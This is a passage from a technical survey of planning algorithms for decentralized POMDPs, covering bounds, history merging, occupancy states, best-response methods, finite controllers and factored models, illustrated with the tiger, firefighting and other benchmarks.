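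The bound can't be too low because the agents, like an MPOMDP team, can ignore what they learn. Koops and colleagues express this as a constrained maximisation. In a real joint policy, an agent must act the same way in any two situations that look the same to it. Sharing removes some of these constraints, and removing constraints can't lower a maximum. The same argument shows that sharing less gives a tighter bound.

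For a team that listens for the first two of three steps, the bounds work out like this:

| Assumption | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The agents see where the tiger is before the last step | 16.00 |
| They share both of their sounds before the last step | 13.02 |
| They share only their first sounds | 8.82 |
| They share nothing (the true best value) | 5.19 |

Suppose the agents compare their first sounds. The sounds agree with probability 0.745, and the tiger is then on the side they indicate with probability 0.97. In that case, the best plan is for both agents to open the other door at the last step whatever they hear next, which is worth 17.89. If the first sounds disagree, the agents should listen again at the last step, for −2. The weighted average is 12.82, and subtracting 4 for listening in the first two steps gives 8.82.

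After the imaginary exchange, the agents face a shorter Dec-POMDP with a new starting belief. RS-MAA∗ applies the same search to it. That search needs its own bounds, which come from searches on still shorter problems, until the problems are very short. Finishing every search would take far too long, but the highest score on an A∗ list is always an upper bound, so a search can stop early and still return a valid, if looser, bound. Koops and colleagues usually stopped after 200 nodes.

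They also limited the exchange to observations from the first few steps. This works very well for the tiger problem, because earlier sounds are useless once an agent has opened a door. Older bounds assume that the agents share everything, or everything except their latest observations, throughout the problem. The resulting scores are far too high, so the planner has to explore many branches that a tighter bound would cut.

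### Merging histories

Hearing left and then right tells a tiger agent exactly as much as hearing right and then left. Oliehoek and colleagues turned this into a general test. A planner can merge two of an agent's local histories if both give the same probability to every combination of the state and the other agents' histories:

Pr(s, others' histories | history 1) = Pr(s, others' histories | history 2)

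The agent then has the same expectations about the world and about what its partners will do after either history, whatever policies the partners follow from here on. Any continuation is worth the same after both histories, so there is always an optimal joint policy that treats them alike, and merging them is lossless. Matching beliefs about the state alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent's best action also depends on what its partners have observed.

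After two rounds of listening, merging reduces each agent's four histories to three. The planner then has 729 ways to choose actions for the third step instead of 6,561. Merged histories also stay equivalent if the agent takes the same action and makes the same observation after each, so the planner can extend the merged groups step by step without listing every history. Koops and colleagues found that RS-MAA∗ solved the seven-step tiger problem in 2 seconds with merging but ran out of memory without it.

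How many histories can be merged depends on the partial policy as well as the problem. In one benchmark, two firefighters tackle a row of three houses and observe how strongly the house they visited is still burning. GMAA∗-ICE took 4.4 seconds to solve the five-step version but less than a tenth of a second to solve the six-step version. The best six-step policy starts by sending both firefighters to the middle house, where together they are certain to put the fire out. They then learn nothing new from their observations, so their histories merge. The best five-step policy sends them to different houses, where they do learn from what they observe.

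### A distribution that no agent sees

A single agent can plan with a belief about the state, but Dec-POMDP agents have no shared belief while they act. A planner working beforehand has no observations, but it knows which rules it has given the agents, and from these it can compute the probability of every situation they might be in. This distribution is called the occupancy state, and Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues used it to solve Dec-POMDPs as continuous-state MDPs.

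The occupancy state at step t gives the probability σₜ(s, θ) that the environment is in state s and the agents have the joint history θ, given the initial distribution and all the rules chosen for earlier steps. If both tiger agents listen once, there are two states and four joint histories, so the occupancy state consists of eight probabilities. For example, "tiger left, both heard left" has probability 0.5 × 0.85² = 0.361, and "tiger left, both heard right" has probability 0.011.

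The planner now chooses a joint decision rule, which gives each agent an action for each of its own histories. If the rule assigns joint action a to joint history θ, the next occupancy state follows from

σₜ₊₁(s′, θao) = Σₛ σₜ(s, θ) × Pr(s′ | s, a) × Pr(o | a, s′)

where θao is the old joint history with the new action and observation added. The tiger and the sounds are still random, but the distribution over them isn't. The planner therefore faces a deterministic MDP whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. The agents' privacy survives as a limit on those rules, since an agent's action may depend only on its own history.

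This restores the principle behind ordinary dynamic programming, that the best way to continue depends only on the current state. The occupancy states form a continuous space, so the planner can't list them. But for any fixed plan for the remaining steps, the expected reward is an average weighted by the occupancy probabilities, so it is a linear function of them. The best achievable value is the maximum of finitely many such functions. A plan worked out for one occupancy state therefore also gives a lower bound on the best achievable value at every other occupancy state for the same step.

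Dibangoye and colleagues built these ideas into an algorithm called feature-based heuristic search value iteration, or FB-HSVI. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and simulates promising sequences of decision rules, tightening the bounds as it goes. It stops when the two bounds at the starting point differ by less than a chosen error. It also merges equivalent histories and uses integer programming to choose a joint decision rule without trying them all. The result is near-exact, with the permitted error usually set to 0.01.

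Choosing a joint rule still takes the most computation. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) let the planner pick one agent's rule at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. This reduces the worst-case computation for an update from doubly exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, but requires more planning steps. The occupancy state can still grow exponentially with time.

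The program is guaranteed to approach an optimal policy if it runs for long enough. With one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory, the best of three runs handled ten steps with up to five agents in the tiger problem or seven in the recycling robots problem. For two agents and 100 steps, its policies were about as good as FB-HSVI's or better wherever both had results.

Not all of these policies are optimal. A method that is optimal in the limit may still be some way from the optimum after an hour. For 20 steps of the two-agent tiger problem, Peralez and colleagues report 30.37 for their own method and 28.75 for FB-HSVI. But following the best three-step plan five times and then the best five-step plan, with the agents forgetting everything between plans, is worth 5 × 5.19 + 7.03 = 32.98. With five agents, their eight-step policy is worth −5.43, but listening for four steps and then using their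 four-step policy would give about −4.16.

### The records

The table below compares GMAA∗-ICE with RS-MAA∗. The results come from tests by Koops and colleagues, who allowed 16 gigabytes of memory and one hour per problem, except the GMAA∗-ICE result for the broadcast channel, which comes from later work by Koops with a 30-minute limit. The times are for RS-MAA∗ at the longest horizon it solved.

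| Benchmark | GMAA∗-ICE | RS-MAA∗ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 steps | 12 steps | 762 s |
| Mars rovers | 4 | 9 | 160 s |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 5 | 6 | 12 s |
| Pushing boxes | 4 | 5 | 6 s |
| Hotels | 2,000 | 2,000 | 557 s |
| Recycling robots | 80 | 1,500 | 113 s |
| Broadcast channel | 900 | 2,000 | 1,342 s |

RS-MAA∗ isn't always better. In the problem with three burning houses, it ran out of memory at seven steps, while GMAA∗-ICE solved the problem for 1,000 steps. The best policy puts out all the fires in six steps, so the extra steps add nothing.

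The same program solves 1,500 steps of the recycling benchmark but only 12 of another problem, although both have two agents with three actions and two observations each. The recycling benchmark is a reduced version of the office-cleaning problem in which each robot's own state is whether its battery is high or low. Each robot observes its own battery level, and neither affects the other's. A robot's history therefore never matters beyond its current battery level, and merging leaves two groups of histories per robot at every step. The planner chooses from at most 3⁴ = 81 joint rules at each step, even at step 1,500.

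The broadcast channel problem, where two agents must avoid transmitting at the same time, is even easier in this respect. Under the best policy they never collide, so their observations give them no information and all of an agent's histories merge into one.

Agents in the tiger problem can't forget in this way. While both keep listening, only the count of sounds from each side matters, so the number of groups grows by one per step. Once one agent might have opened a door, the order of the sounds matters too, because the tiger may have moved. In the five-step problem, Oliehoek and colleagues found an average of about 40 combinations of merged histories at the last step, compared with 4 for the recycling robots.

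The best policies for the longer tiger problems are simple. From six steps onwards, every optimal value that Koops and colleagues found equals 5.19 plus the optimal value for three steps fewer. The twelve-step optimum of 20.76 is what the team gets by following the three-step plan four times. That policy is easy to guess, but it took the 762 seconds to prove that none of the other joint policies, whose number has 3,908 digits, does better.

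FB-HSVI goes further on some problems if a small error is acceptable. Koops and colleagues report that it solved the Mars, grid and box-pushing problems for ten steps, to within 0.01 of the optimum. The box-pushing claim is doubtful, because Peralez and colleagues later found a policy worth 224.26, while FB-HSVI's was worth 223.74. Unless the two results come from slightly different versions of the problem, FB-HSVI's policy was not within 0.01 of the optimum.

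The records for solving the tiger and recycling robots problems exactly appear to have stood since 2023. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) applies exact search to a different problem, in which agents can sometimes communicate. For ordinary Dec-POMDPs, *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) still treats FB-HSVI as a state-of-the-art baseline, alongside a faster variant of RS-MAA∗ that does not guarantee optimality.

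All the benchmarks in the table have two agents. Exact results for larger teams are rare and cover very few steps. Oliehoek and colleagues tried a firefighting problem in which each agent can reach only two houses. Within twelve hours, their methods solved the problem for four steps with three or four agents, but for only two steps with five or six.

Real problems also tend to have far more states than the benchmarks. The largest benchmark Koops used has 2,025. A model of a few drones searching for survivors would quickly exceed that, because its states would have to include the drones' positions, their battery levels and the places where victims might be. Koops names the number of states as the main reason most practical applications remain out of reach.

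## What is gained and lost by settling for a good joint policy?

Exact planners can solve the tiger problem for about a dozen steps and handle models with a couple of thousand states. Planners that settle for a good policy reach a hundred steps on all the usual benchmarks, and one recent method is designed for models with millions of states. These planners don't prove that their policy is optimal. Some offer a weaker guarantee, such as that no agent could improve the result by changing its own policy alone, while others guarantee only that they will finish. For a particular problem, it is often possible to compute an upper bound separately and compare the policy's value with it, which limits how far the policy can be from optimal.

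### Improving one agent at a time

Nair and colleagues used the two-agent tiger problem to test a method called joint equilibrium-based search for policies, or JESP:

1. Give every agent a starting policy.
2. Pick one agent, hold the others' policies fixed and compute its best response.
3. If the best response raises the team's value, switch the agent to it.
4. Go on to the next agent, and stop when no agent can improve.

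Partners with fixed policies are part of the environment, so step 2 is a single-agent POMDP. Every switch raises the team's value and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure must stop. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part.

Such an equilibrium can be a trap. Suppose two agents act once, without observing anything. One picks a row of this table, the other picks a column, and the team receives the number in the cell:

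| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Row 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

From any of the four cells worth 0, an agent that changes alone gets either another 0 or −12. JESP stops there, because both agents would have to change at once to reach the 8. It would still stop there if the 8 were a million, so its guarantee doesn't ensure any particular fraction of the best value.

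A randomised start doesn't avoid the trap. If the column agent picks each column with equal probability, the expected payoff is −5.33 for row 1 and −4 for each of the other rows, so the row agent avoids row 1, where the payoff of 8 is. It would choose row 1 only if the column agent picked column 1 with a probability above 37.5%.

Planners therefore run JESP from several starting points and keep the best result. If the column agent starts with a single column chosen at random, one run in three reaches the 8. Restarts help much less when a policy contains many such choices. Suppose both agents first see the same signal, one of ten, and each signal leads to its own copy of the table. Then only one run in 59,049 reaches the 8 for all ten signals.

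The tiger policy worth −63.2, in which both agents listen once and then open the door the sound came from, is a trap of this kind. They would get −4 if they both listened twice instead.

### Keeping only a few policy trees

Memory-bounded dynamic programming (MBDP), published in 2007, builds policy trees backwards from the last step, like the exact method of Hansen and colleagues. But it keeps only a fixed number of trees per agent, called maxTrees, whereas the exact method keeps every tree that might be useful in some situation. To choose which trees to keep, MBDP runs rough policies, such as random behaviour or the best plan for agents who can see the state, forwards from the start to find beliefs the team is likely to reach. It then keeps the best combination of trees for each belief.

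The computing time then grows only linearly with the horizon. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012) reports that the original algorithm handled 100,000 steps of the broadcast channel problem within 24 hours. But the number of trees in each round grew exponentially with the number of observations. With two agents, two actions, five observations and maxTrees set to 5, the algorithm has to evaluate (2 × 5⁵)² = 39,062,500 pairs of trees.

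The improved version builds branches only for each agent's most likely observations. It then fills in the missing branches by trying the available subtrees and keeping whichever does best. Seuken and Zilberstein prove that this shortcut costs at most

T² × (1 − ε) × (Rmax − Rmin)

where T is the horizon and Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. The number ε is the probability that the next observations are among those the planner considered, in the worst case over all steps, histories and joint actions.

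Suppose ε is 0.99 and the reward at each step can vary by 20 points. Over 10 steps, the bound on the loss is 20 points out of a possible 200. Over 100 steps it is 2,000, the entire range of possible totals, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound also leaves out the loss from keeping too few trees. Seuken and Zilberstein say that a complete bound is missing and is hard to get because the right tree for an agent depends on what its partners will do as well as on the state, and a planner working backwards hasn't yet settled what the partners do earlier.

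Without an upper bound, it is easy to mistake a good policy for an optimal one. MBDP found a policy with a value of 90.29 for 100 steps of the broadcast channel problem, and Seuken and Zilberstein thought its results were probably optimal at every horizon. Later exact work found an optimal value of 90.76, assuming both values are for the same version of the problem.

### Giving agents a fixed amount of memory

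A policy tree for a long task is too large to store, and an endless task has no last step to build backwards from. A finite-state controller replaces the tree with a fixed set of nodes. Each node specifies an action, and each observation determines the next node.

An agent needs only six nodes to repeat the three-step tiger plan forever. It listens in the starting node, moves to "heard left" or "heard right", and listens again. Depending on the second sound, it moves to a node that opens the left door, opens the right door or listens, and then returns to the start. By step 30, it could have heard any of 537 million sequences of sounds, but the same six nodes are still enough. Two such agents earn 51.91 over 30 steps.

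Controllers also make best responses easier to compute. Once the partner has a controller, an agent can reason about the partner's current node instead of the partner's whole history. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of JESP that do this for tasks with no end. The agent plans over an enlarged state, made up of the real state, the partners' nodes and its own latest observation. In the tiger problem with six-node controllers, that makes 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 combinations.

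If later rewards count for less, a large enough controller can get as close to the best value as one likes, because it can store the whole tree for a long finite horizon. A controller with few nodes has no such guarantee. Methods that adjust all the controllers together can also get stuck in poor local optima, which You and colleagues identify as the main weakness of these methods.

An agent can also forget old observations. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, adapted their exact A∗ search to policies that depend only on the time and the last k observations, usually two or three. With k = 3, an agent in the tiger problem has at most eight cases to distinguish at any step. The algorithm, PF-MAA∗, also limits how many partial policies it extends. As the search goes on, it drops partial policies that cover too few steps, even if their scores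 are promising. This ensures that it produces a complete policy within a set number of extensions, but the policy may be poor.

Allowing more memory can make the result worse, because the search has more policies to consider and can miss the good ones. For 100 steps of the tiger problem, PF-MAA∗ found a policy worth 169.30 with k = 2 when its estimates covered the next two steps in detail. With k = 3 and the same two-step estimates, it found one worth 15.43, even though it could still have chosen any k = 2 policy. Extending the detailed estimates to three steps raised the value to 170.91.

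### Changing one step at a time

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) proposes a best-response method, RS-CPI, for agents with a fixed number of memory states. Each agent uses its latest observation and current memory state to choose its action and next memory state, and the rule for choosing can differ from step to step. For a given amount of memory, each round of updates takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

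RS-CPI tries to avoid traps by making the agents optimistic at first. Instead of the average reward, an agent maximises

(1/λ) × log E[e^(λX)]

where X is the total reward and a larger λ gives more weight to good outcomes. Take the payoff table again, with a column agent that picks at random. With λ = 0.1, row 1 scores −0.59 and the other rows score −2.65, so the row agent now picks row 1. The column agent then does best with column 1, and the team gets 8. RS-CPI gradually lowers λ to zero, so the final rounds maximise the ordinary average.

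Optimism doesn't help if the partner is certain to pick column 2, because row 1 then always gives −12. RS-CPI therefore moves an agent only part of the way to its best response at each update, which keeps the other actions possible for a while.

For a fixed λ, the paper proves that the method converges to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its rule at a single step. This is weaker than JESP's guarantee, which lets an agent change its whole policy. Suppose two tiger agents with two memory states each listen at every step and never use their memory. If one agent changes only its action at one step, it can use only one sound to choose a door, and opening one is worth −7.5 on average, instead of −2 for listening. If it changes only what it remembers, the value stays the same because none of its later actions depend on its memory. Always listening therefore satisfies the guarantee,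 with a value of −6 over three steps. But an agent that both remembered the first sound and opened a door when the second one matched would raise the value to −0.28.

In the experiments, the two versions of the algorithm without the partial moves earned exactly −2 per step at every horizon tested on the tiger problem, the same as always listening.

The full method does much better, but still falls short of what its memory allows. For 100 steps of the tiger problem, the best of five runs with two memory states produced a policy worth 120.30. Two memory states are enough for the three-step plan, since an agent can store the first sound and compare it with the second. Repeating that plan 33 times and listening once at the end is worth 169.30, so the best run fell at least 49 points short for reasons other than limited memory.

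Some problems that look large need little memory. The box-pushing benchmark has 100 states, compared with two in the tiger problem. In it, two robots earn 10 for each small box they deliver and 100 for a large box that they have to push together. Robots that reacted only to the time and what was directly in front of them earned 2,228.57 over 100 steps, and four memory states raised this only to 2,421.33.

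### When only the starting state is uncertain

Yang You and colleagues handle much larger models by removing most of the randomness. In their deterministic Dec-POMDPs, each joint action has one possible result, and each result produces one possible joint observation. Only the initial state is uncertain. This suits a team of robots that doesn't know which paths are blocked but can reliably tell when it reaches a blocked one.

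Iterative deterministic POMDP planning (IDPP) is a form of JESP. If the partners follow deterministic controllers, an agent's best-response problem is deterministic too, because the state and the partners' current controller nodes determine everything the partners will do. Each observation can then only rule out possible starting states. For example, if ten paths may each be open or blocked, there are 1,024 possible starting states, and inspecting one path eliminates half of them. IDPP passes each best-response problem to a solver that exploits this structure.

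You and colleagues introduce benchmarks that scale to millions of states and thousands of observations per agent. The guarantee is still only a Nash equilibrium, and even that requires the solver to find a true best response each time. Deterministic models can have the same traps, since the payoff table above has no randomness. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting policies. IDPP computes each agent's first policy by assuming that its partners can see the full state and act on it.

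Sensors that sometimes misread don't fit this model. The tiger problem, for example, is outside it.

### How far from the best?

The value of any policy π is a lower bound on the best value V∗. If a planner can also find an upper bound U, then

V(π) ≤ V∗ ≤ U

and the policy can't be more than U − V(π) below the best. It doesn't matter how the planner found the policy.

The bounds in exact A∗ search mostly take too much time or memory to compute for long horizons. Koops and colleagues address this with TR-MAA∗, which supposes that the agents learn the true state every few steps. Like the imaginary exchange of observations in exact search, this can't lower the best achievable value. Each time the agents learn the state, the planner only has to consider one starting point for each possible state, instead of an exponentially growing number of beliefs. The problem becomes a chain of short Dec-POMDPs,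 each typically three or five steps long.

In box pushing, settling for a good joint policy loses less than 1% of the optimal value. Over 100 steps, PF-MAA∗ found a policy worth 2,433.51, and TR-MAA∗ computed an upper bound of 2,453.43 on the value of any policy. Even if the agents could see the state at every step, the bound would be 2,628.14.

The next table gives the best policy values and upper bounds for five two-agent benchmarks over 100 steps. All the figures come from Koops and colleagues except the policy value for the Mars rovers, which RS-CPI achieved with three memory states.

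| Benchmark | Policy found | Upper bound | Gap as a share of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 94.35 | 94.38 | 0.03% |
| Box pushing | 2,433.51 | 2,453.43 | 0.8% |
| Mars rovers | 253.93 | 265.73 | 4.4% |
| Tiger | 170.91 | 206.44 | 17% |
| Smaller grid, two observations | 75.97 | 97.56 | 22% |

A wide gap may mean that the policy is poor, that the bound is loose, or both. In the tiger problem, the bound is probably loose. If three extra steps keep adding 5.19 to the optimum, as they do up to twelve steps, the policy's value of 170.91 is exactly optimal for 100 steps. Bounds that assume the state is revealed are especially loose here, because agents who know where the tiger is can go straight for the treasure. TR-MAA∗ makes this assumption and gives a bound of 436.73. The 206.44 in the table comes from the older RS-MAA∗, which assumes instead that the agents share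 observations.

At 50 steps, however, the tiger policy is also suboptimal. PF-MAA∗ found a policy worth 81.03, but following the three-step plan 15 times and then the best five-step plan is worth 84.89.

On the smaller grid, it is harder to tell whether the upper bound is loose or the policy is poor. The bound is barely below the 98.81 that agents could earn if they saw the state at every step, so it is probably loose. But Koops and colleagues point out that the best long-horizon policies there require moves that look bad in the short run, which their search tends to miss.

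The percentages can mislead because they depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 100 to every reward in the tiger problem would not change the agents' choices, but it would shrink the gap from 17% to about 0.3%. For box pushing, a better baseline is the score of agents who act at random, about −120. The policy found covers more than 99% of the distance from that score to the upper bound.

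Finding a nearly optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time pair of algorithms can bring the two bounds within a fixed error of each other on every problem. Such a pair would solve the approximation problem efficiently, which is impossible. The gap can still be small on a particular problem, and a small gap certifies the policy for that model, starting distribution and horizon. Changing any of these means computing the bounds again.

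A certificate also depends on the software being right. Koops and colleagues found policies with values above some of the upper bounds from the near-exact planner FB-HSVI, so those bounds can't be valid. They checked the values of their own policies with a separate program. An upper bound is harder to check because it must hold for every possible policy, including those nobody has evaluated.

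## How can planning reach hundreds of agents?

Nearly all the benchmarks so far have two agents. With ten or more, the model itself becomes too large to write down. Suppose ten firefighters stand in a row between eleven houses, each house has one of three fire levels, and each firefighter can go to the house on the left or the one on the right. There are 3¹¹ = 177,147 states and 1,024 joint actions, so a table giving the probability of each next state for every state and joint action has about 3 × 10¹³ entries.

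Most of that table is redundant because a house's next fire level depends only on its current level, the levels next door and whether the nearest firefighters go there. One small table per house, with 3,024 numbers in all, contains the same information.

### Models made of small parts

A factored Dec-POMDP takes advantage of this. As Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki (2015), in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning*, define it, the state consists of several variables, called factors, each with its own table of transition probabilities. Each agent has its own observation table, and the team's reward is a sum of local rewards:

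R(s, a, s′) = Σₗ Rˡ(xₗ, aₗ, x′ₗ)

Here xₗ and aₗ are the factors and actions that matter to local reward l, and x′ₗ are the values of those factors at the next step. Any Dec-POMDP can be written in this form, but doing so helps only if each table and each local reward involves few factors and agents.

The firefighters come from a standard example called the firefighting graph. Each agent observes only whether there are flames at the house it visited. Fires can spread to neighbouring houses, and two agents at the same house are certain to put its fire out. The team receives a penalty for each burning house, which grows with the intensity of the fire.

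Factored models assume that most agents affect each other only through a few neighbours, which would let a planner solve small problems and combine the results. This approach works very well for a single decision but much less well over many steps.

### Choosing a joint action one agent at a time

Suppose the agents act once and know all the payoffs. Guestrin, Koller and Parr's *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* represents this problem as a coordination graph. Each node is an agent, and an edge joins two agents if some part of the payoff depends on both their actions.

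For four firefighters A, B, C and D between five houses, the graph is a line. A can reach houses 1 and 2, B can reach 2 and 3, and so on. This table gives the damage that the team prevents at each house:

| House | Nobody goes | One agent goes | Two agents go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | – |

Variable elimination finds the best joint action by removing one agent at a time:

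1. A's choice matters only at houses 1 and 2. If B goes left, A should join it at house 2 for 10, since splitting up earns 5 + 4 = 9. If B goes right, A should go left for 5. Two numbers now replace A: 10 if B goes left and 5 if B goes right.
2. If C goes left, B earns 10 + 6 = 16 by going left and 5 + 8 = 13 by going right. If C goes right, B earns 10 by going left and 5 + 6 = 11 by going right. The numbers that replace A and B are 16 if C goes left and 11 if C goes right.
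3. If D goes left, C earns 16 + 2 = 18 by going left and 11 + 9 = 20 by going right. If D goes right, C earns 16 by going left and 11 + 2 = 13 by going right. That leaves 20 if D goes left and 16 if D goes right.
4. D earns 20 by going left and 16 + 5 = 21 by going right, so it goes right.

Working backwards, C goes left, B goes left and A goes right. The total is 21, the best of the 16 joint actions.

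The savings grow quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents with three actions each have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint actions. If the agents form a line and each interacts only with its neighbors, the whole payoff fits in 19 tables of 9 entries each, and elimination goes through each table once.

Other graphs are harder because removing an agent can create new links. Guestrin and colleagues give an example with four agents in a square, where agent 4 shares payoffs with agents 2 and 3. Agent 4's best action depends on both of them, so the table that replaces agent 4 links agents 2 and 3, which were not linked before. The amount of computation depends on the graph's induced width w, which is the largest number of neighbours any agent still has when it is removed, under the best order of removal. For n agents with |A| actions each, the new tables have at most n|A|ʷ entries.

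The width is 1 for a line, 2 for a ring and 10 for a 10 × 10 grid. With three actions per agent, the largest new table for the grid's hundred agents has 59,049 entries, which is still manageable. But if all twenty agents share payoffs with each other, removing the first agent creates a table with 3¹⁹ entries, and filling each entry requires comparing three actions, which is as much work as listing every joint action.

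Max-plus is a cheaper method for such graphs. Neighbouring agents repeatedly send each other messages, with one number for each action of the receiver. The message from agent i to agent j is

μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ μₖᵢ(aᵢ) ]

where fᵢⱼ is the payoff they share and the sum covers the latest messages to i from its other neighbours. Each agent then picks the action with the highest total over its incoming messages. In the example above, the 10 and 5 that replaced A are exactly the message from A to B, if the payoff A and B share includes house 1.

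On a graph without loops, the messages settle and, if there are no ties, give the best joint action. On a graph with loops, an agent's own preferences can come back to it through its neighbours, and it counts them again. The messages may then never settle, or may settle on a poor joint action. The benefit is that each message stays small. On the 10 × 10 grid, each round has 360 messages of three numbers each.

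Either method requires communication or shared observations at run time, so agents with only private observations can't use it. The payoffs change with the fires, so each agent in Guestrin and colleagues' method must see the state variables that its payoff depends on. The agents then pass messages before every action. On a line of twenty agents, the messages must cross all 19 links in both directions.

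### When distant agents stay separate

A planner can still use variable elimination before the agents start, by treating a whole local policy as one "action". This works only if the value of a joint policy splits into small parts, as the payoff did.

*Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Nair, Varakantham and colleagues, 2005) introduced the networked distributed POMDP, or ND-POMDP. In this model, as with the two robots meeting on a grid, no agent can affect another's local state or observations. There may also be an external state that no agent can affect. In a sensor network, for example, a target moves the same way wherever the sensors point, but two neighbouring sensors may have to point at the same spot to locate it.

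What happens to each sensor then depends only on its own policy and the target. The expected reward for a pair depends only on that pair's policies, so

V(π) = Σₑ Vₑ(πₑ)

where e runs over the edges of the coordination graph and πₑ contains the policies of the agents on that edge.

Suppose twenty sensors in a line have two actions and two observations each and act for three steps. Each sensor has 2⁷ = 128 local policies, which makes about 1.4 × 10⁴² joint policies. With the sum above, 19 tables of 16,384 entries each are enough. A fourth step raises the number of policies per sensor to 32,768 and the size of each table to about a billion entries. Locality prevents the explosion as agents are added, but not as the horizon grows.

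Nair and colleagues proposed a local search and a slower search that is guaranteed to find the best joint policy. Both need an accurate model in advance. Zhang and Lesser say in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs* that such a model is usually hard to obtain.

### How influence spreads

The value in the firefighting problem doesn't split in this way, although its graph looks just as local as the sensor network's. If the first agent leaves its house burning, the fire can spread to the next house and then to the one after that. Influence also spreads through what the agents see, because an agent that finds flames at one house may stay there and leave its other house unprotected.

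An agent's influence spreads one house per step, so given enough time, every agent affects every house. A house's fire level depends on the two agents beside it after one step, on up to four agents after two steps, and on up to eight after four steps. Those eight agents have 2¹²⁰ joint policies for a four-step problem.

Traffic networks behave similarly. Each traffic light controls one junction, but the cars it lets through reach other junctions later.

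### Replacing the rest of the system with probabilities

Even when distant agents matter, an agent may not need to know much about them. A waiter has to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook prepares it. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, use this example to introduce influence-based abstraction. It builds a small model for one agent, given fixed policies for the others, in two steps:

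1. Find the outside variables and actions that directly affect the small model, called the influence sources. For each local history, compute their probabilities.
2. Use these probabilities to fill in the transition tables at the boundary, and discard the rest of the system.

If u stands for the influence sources, the probability of a boundary variable's next value x′ is

Pr(x′ | x, a, D) = Σᵤ Pr(x′ | x, a, u) × I(u | D)

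where x is the local state, a is the local action and D is the part of the local history that helps to predict u. The distribution I is the influence. Suppose a firefighter working alone puts out a fire with probability 0.6. If an agent is at a boundary house and its history implies a 30% chance that an outside agent will come too, the fire goes out with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The history can matter even if the agent sees its entire local state. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) describes a rover that moves more reliably when a satellite sends it a route plan. Suppose the satellite has enough power to send three plans, and sends one with probability one half at each step until it has sent all three. The chance of another plan then drops to zero, so the rover has to remember how many it has received, but it can ignore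 everything else about the satellite.

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling prove that, under this abstraction, a best response in the small model is also a best response in the full model. But it is best only given the other agents' current policies, so a planner that improves one agent at a time this way can still get stuck at a local optimum, as JESP can. A planner can also search over influences instead of policies. Two satellite policies that send plans with the same probabilities have the same influence on the rover, even if they manage the battery differently, so there may be far fewer influences than policies to search.

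Computing the influence exactly is usually the obstacle, because the number of relevant local histories can grow exponentially with time, and each history may require a hard calculation about the rest of the system.

### Assuming the best about the neighbours

Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki compute an upper bound on the total value without needing the true influence. They divide the local rewards among small groups of agents and assume that the rest of the system always does whatever is best for each group. They then solve each group's problem and add up the values.

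In the four-agent example, suppose houses 1 and 2 form one group and houses 3, 4 and 5 form another. Agent B stands between the groups, so the bound counts it as visiting houses 2 and 3 at the same time. The first group then contributes at most 10, and the second at most 15, with C and D both at house 4. The bound is therefore 25, while the true optimum is 21.

The best total can't exceed the sum of the groups' optimistic values, because under the best joint policy each group earns no more than it would if all the other agents served only that group. Over several steps, the bound also assumes that the neighbouring houses outside the group are not burning.

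The planner still has to solve each group's problem, which it can simplify by letting the agents in the group see the state or share observations. For a group of five agents and four steps, solving the problem took 2,696 seconds with private observations and about three seconds with the state revealed. The bound with private observations is at least as tight as the bound from either simplification.

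Oliehoek and colleagues used these bounds to judge policies from transfer planning, a heuristic that solves small problems and applies their values to a large one. In four-step firefighting problems with up to 700 agents, the policies' expected penalty for fires was typically 1.4 to 1.7 times the lowest penalty the bound allows. This ratio stayed roughly constant as the number of agents grew. The only previous upper bound on reward for these problems assumed the maximum at every step, which here means no fires at all.

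The results were better on Aloha, a problem in which neighbouring radio stations have to avoid transmitting at the same time. The horizon was three steps:

| Agents | Value of the policy found | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −71.99 | −72.00 | 1.00 |
| 75 | −111.07 | −107.06 | 1.04 |
| 100 | −148.70 | −144.00 | 1.03 |
| 250 | −382.47 | −360.00 | 1.06 |

The policy for 50 agents appears to beat its upper bound because its value is estimated by averaging 10,000 simulations, which leaves a small random error.

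These are strong results for private observations and hundreds of agents, but the horizons are very short. In four steps, no more than eight agents can affect any house in the firefighting problem, even in a row of 700. Over twenty steps, up to forty agents could affect a house, but the largest group solved at that horizon had five.

The firefighting bound is also looser because the groups get so much help from imaginary neighbours. Two agents always put out a fire, so assuming that an extra one is present makes a big difference. Lowering the chance that two agents put out a fire brought the optimistic values closer to the true ones. Larger groups were also less affected, because the imaginary help is a smaller share of their total.

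### Estimating the influence

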